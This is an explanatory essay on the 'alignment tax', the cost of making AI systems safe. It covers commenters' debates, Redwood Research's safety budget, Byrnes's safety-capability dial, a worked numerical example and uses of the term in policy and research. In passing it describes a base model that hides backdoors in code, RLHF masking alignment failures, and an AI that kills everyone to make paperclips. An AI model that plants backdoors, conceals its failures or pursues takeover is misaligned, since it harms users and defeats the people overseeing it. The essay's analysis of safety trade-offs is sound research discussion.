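One commenter on the post thought that the lowest possible tax is zero, and gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Checking whether it is also ethical takes slightly longer, so that check has a small positive tax, even though the technique as a whole improves capability. The post's authors replied that some techniques, such as RLHF, inherently improve alignment and capability together. Counting the two checks separately works for the agent, because a developer could switch off one and keep the other, but this method is harder to apply to a human rating that rewards an answer for being both honest and useful.

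Another commenter raised opportunity cost. If a million dollars of alignment work raises a model's score by 3 points, and the same money spent on chips would have raised it by 5, the alignment work improves the model but leaves it 2 points below where it could have been. The authors replied that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest way to gain an ability. That is possible, but to find out, a developer has to compare the gain from alignment work with the gain from spending the same money elsewhere.

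A third commenter separated the average effect of alignment work on AI's usefulness from the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. For example, alignment research might improve chatbots every year, but a safe superintelligence might still take ten years longer to build than an unsafe one. The authors agreed that this could happen. This seriously limits their optimism, because Christiano and Yudkowsky were mainly worried about the extra difficulty.

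A negative tax might not be good news. One commenter argued that RLHF hides alignment failures and makes AI more profitable, which leads companies to build more of it. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) reports a similar argument from a recent debate. Companies need some alignment before they can release a model, so alignment work on today's models could speed them up without making superintelligence any safer. The opposing side thinks the lessons may carry over to superintelligence, or at least let people safely use somewhat more advanced AI for alignment research. Both sides accept that this work is commercially useful, so they could agree that the tax is negative and still disagree about whether the work reduces the danger.

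### A tax that developers can avoid

Taxes are compulsory, but developers can decline the alignment tax, which is why it worries people. In this respect it is more like an insurance premium.

Redwood Research uses terms that make the choice more obvious. A developer's "safety budget" is how much usefulness it will give up for safety, and "safety tech" determines how much safety it gets in return. This is close to Christiano's distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. Redwood says "budget" is misleading when a company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public chooses measures that satisfy those people over measures that reduce risk most efficiently. Outsiders then have no general budget to increase and have to argue for particular measures.

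The researcher Steven Byrnes has defended the comparison with real taxes, noting that people evade those too. With equally good enforcement, more people will comply with a tax of 0.1 percent than with one of 80 percent. The metaphor is therefore partly right, since a lower alignment tax and better enforcement would both lead more developers to pay it.

Some proposals would make part of the alignment tax compulsory. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would set a minimum share of compute for safety research. As with any real tax, somebody has to give up that compute. In Gan's model it can come from customers, who get less service, or from capability research, which delays new systems. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed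 to 51 percent, and a 25 percent probability to 14 percent. Also cutting capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point under the best rule Gan tested. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they show that a compulsory alignment tax needn't fall mainly on the developer's research.

### Is an unaligned AI a finished product?

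"Tax" also suggests that a developer has a working product and then pays extra to align it. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, objects that models which reliably do what users and developers want are better products. A commenter on the negative-tax post similarly said that an AI which ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned.

The same commenter imagined what a positive tax would look like. A base model is reluctant to work, but occasionally writes professional-looking code, sometimes with a hidden backdoor. After RLHF, the model reliably writes code that looks like a beginner's and has no backdoors. The trained model is safer but may be harder to sell, because a customer who can't detect backdoors may well prefer the professional-looking code.

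Users also sometimes want what alignment is supposed to prevent. A model that refuses to write a scam email is less useful to the scammer but safer for everyone else. Rosenblatt's argument is therefore strongest for training that makes a model follow instructions and weakest for training that protects other people from its user.

Alignment can also remove abilities that nobody would pay for. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) gives the example of an AI that kills everyone so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No customer today needs an AI that plans that far ahead, so removing that ability loses almost nothing of commercial value. The argument is convincing for plans that long, but a company might pay a lot for an AI that can plan a ten-year investment, and it isn't clear how long a plan has to be before it becomes dangerous.

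### Why more safety can still cost something

Byrnes argued in an October 2021 post, listed in LessWrong's entry on the tax, that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable. He compares them to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end. For example, some testing helps developers understand and improve their system, but eventually more testing just takes people and computers away from building the next one. Requiring human approval makes an AI slower, and denying it money or internet access limits what it can do. Byrnes thinks researchers shouldn't reject a safety proposal just because it involves such a dial, but should ask how much capability would be lost at the safer setting.

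*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* claims more generally that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. This claim is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't show that anyone could build the unsafe one or would find it cheaper.

Byrnes could be right even if the tax is negative overall. In this invented example, a company spends *s* million dollars on aligning an AI agent, and the agent completes

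*jobs per day = 60 + 16s − 2s²*

The first few million dollars are spent training the AI to follow instructions, which helps it finish more jobs. Later spending goes on refusals, checks and human approval, which slow it down. Every two million dollars spent also cuts the number of dangerous mistakes to a tenth of what it was.

| Spent on alignment | Jobs per day | Compared with no alignment | Effect of the next million | Dangerous mistakes per million jobs |
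|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | +14 | 1,000 |
| 2 million | 84 | +24 | +6 | 100 |
| 4 million | 92 | +32 | −2 | 10 |
| 6 million | 84 | +24 | −10 | 1 |
| 8 million | 60 | 0 | −18 | 0.1 |

A company that cared only about completing jobs would spend 4 million on alignment. If the public wanted no more than one dangerous mistake per million jobs, the company would have to spend 6 million. It would then complete 24 more jobs a day than if it had spent nothing, but 8 fewer than if it had stopped at 4 million. The loss of 8 matters more for competition, because a selfish rival would spend 4 million rather than nothing.

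*The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that such trade-offs remain and claims only that some techniques can improve the whole curve. Suppose a better technique changes the formula to 60 + 20*s* − 2*s*², while spending has the same effect on mistakes as before. The selfish company now spends 5 million, completes 110 jobs a day and makes about 3 dangerous mistakes per million jobs instead of 10. So the technique makes the company safer without anyone having to persuade it. Getting down to one mistake per million still means completing fewer jobs, but only 2 fewer a day instead of 8.

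Going further could cost much more. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. In the example, a millionfold reduction in mistakes would take 12 million dollars. With the original technique, the agent would stop working before that point. With the better one, it would complete 12 jobs a day, and no company would choose that over 110. Russell thinks safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation.

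### The word in public debate

Rosenblatt wrote for policymakers in Washington and warned that they might lose interest in alignment research if its supporters kept presenting it as a tax. He compared alignment to the F-16, a fighter whose designers insisted on low weight, which military leaders first dismissed as impractical, and which went on to sell around the world. A few days earlier, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* had made much the same argument on LessWrong using solar power. According to both pieces, alignment may cost more at first, but investment should bring the cost down.

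Rosenblatt lists ten studies in which alignment techniques improved performance. Some, such as one on training a model to criticise wrong solutions in mathematics, could just as well count as capability research. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found a way to reduce a loss of performance caused by RLHF, so it is odd evidence that alignment doesn't reduce performance. Rosenblatt works for AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and wants more public support for it.

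Rosenblatt's proposals include grants and preferential contracts for companies that adopt good alignment methods, and a rule that computing centres on federal land set aside part of their compute for alignment research. This rule would be closer to a real tax than anything Christiano described. Rosenblatt's argument can still be consistent, because research that benefits every developer may be worth more than any one of them will pay for it.

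Other writers have pointed to improvements in alignment without determining the size of the tax. AEI, a think tank in Washington, reported that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became more aligned during 2025. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have also been more aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Neither observation shows that the tax is negative, since the models might have been even more capable without the alignment work. The older view also persists. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports industry insiders saying that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

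Technical researchers still use the word, even when they think developers can avoid the cost. A section of *Lying Is Just a Phase* is titled "The Tax Is a Design Choice". In five model families, benchmark scores that had seemed to move in opposite directions rose and fell together after the researchers divided them by each model's width, a measure of how much information it handles at each step. But dividing both scores by the same number can produce this result by itself. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on one test, and 60, 50 and 40 on another. If their widths are 1, 2 and 4, the adjusted scores are 40, 25 and 15 on the first test and 60, 25 and 10 on the second. Both now fall as width increases.

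*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the word differently, to describe how training a model towards one value changes its behaviour on others. It measured this with 29,568 examples and four models, and found that two methods that improved the target value by similar amounts could have very different effects on the rest. A model could have a high tax in this sense without any loss of capability, money or time compared with an unaligned model.
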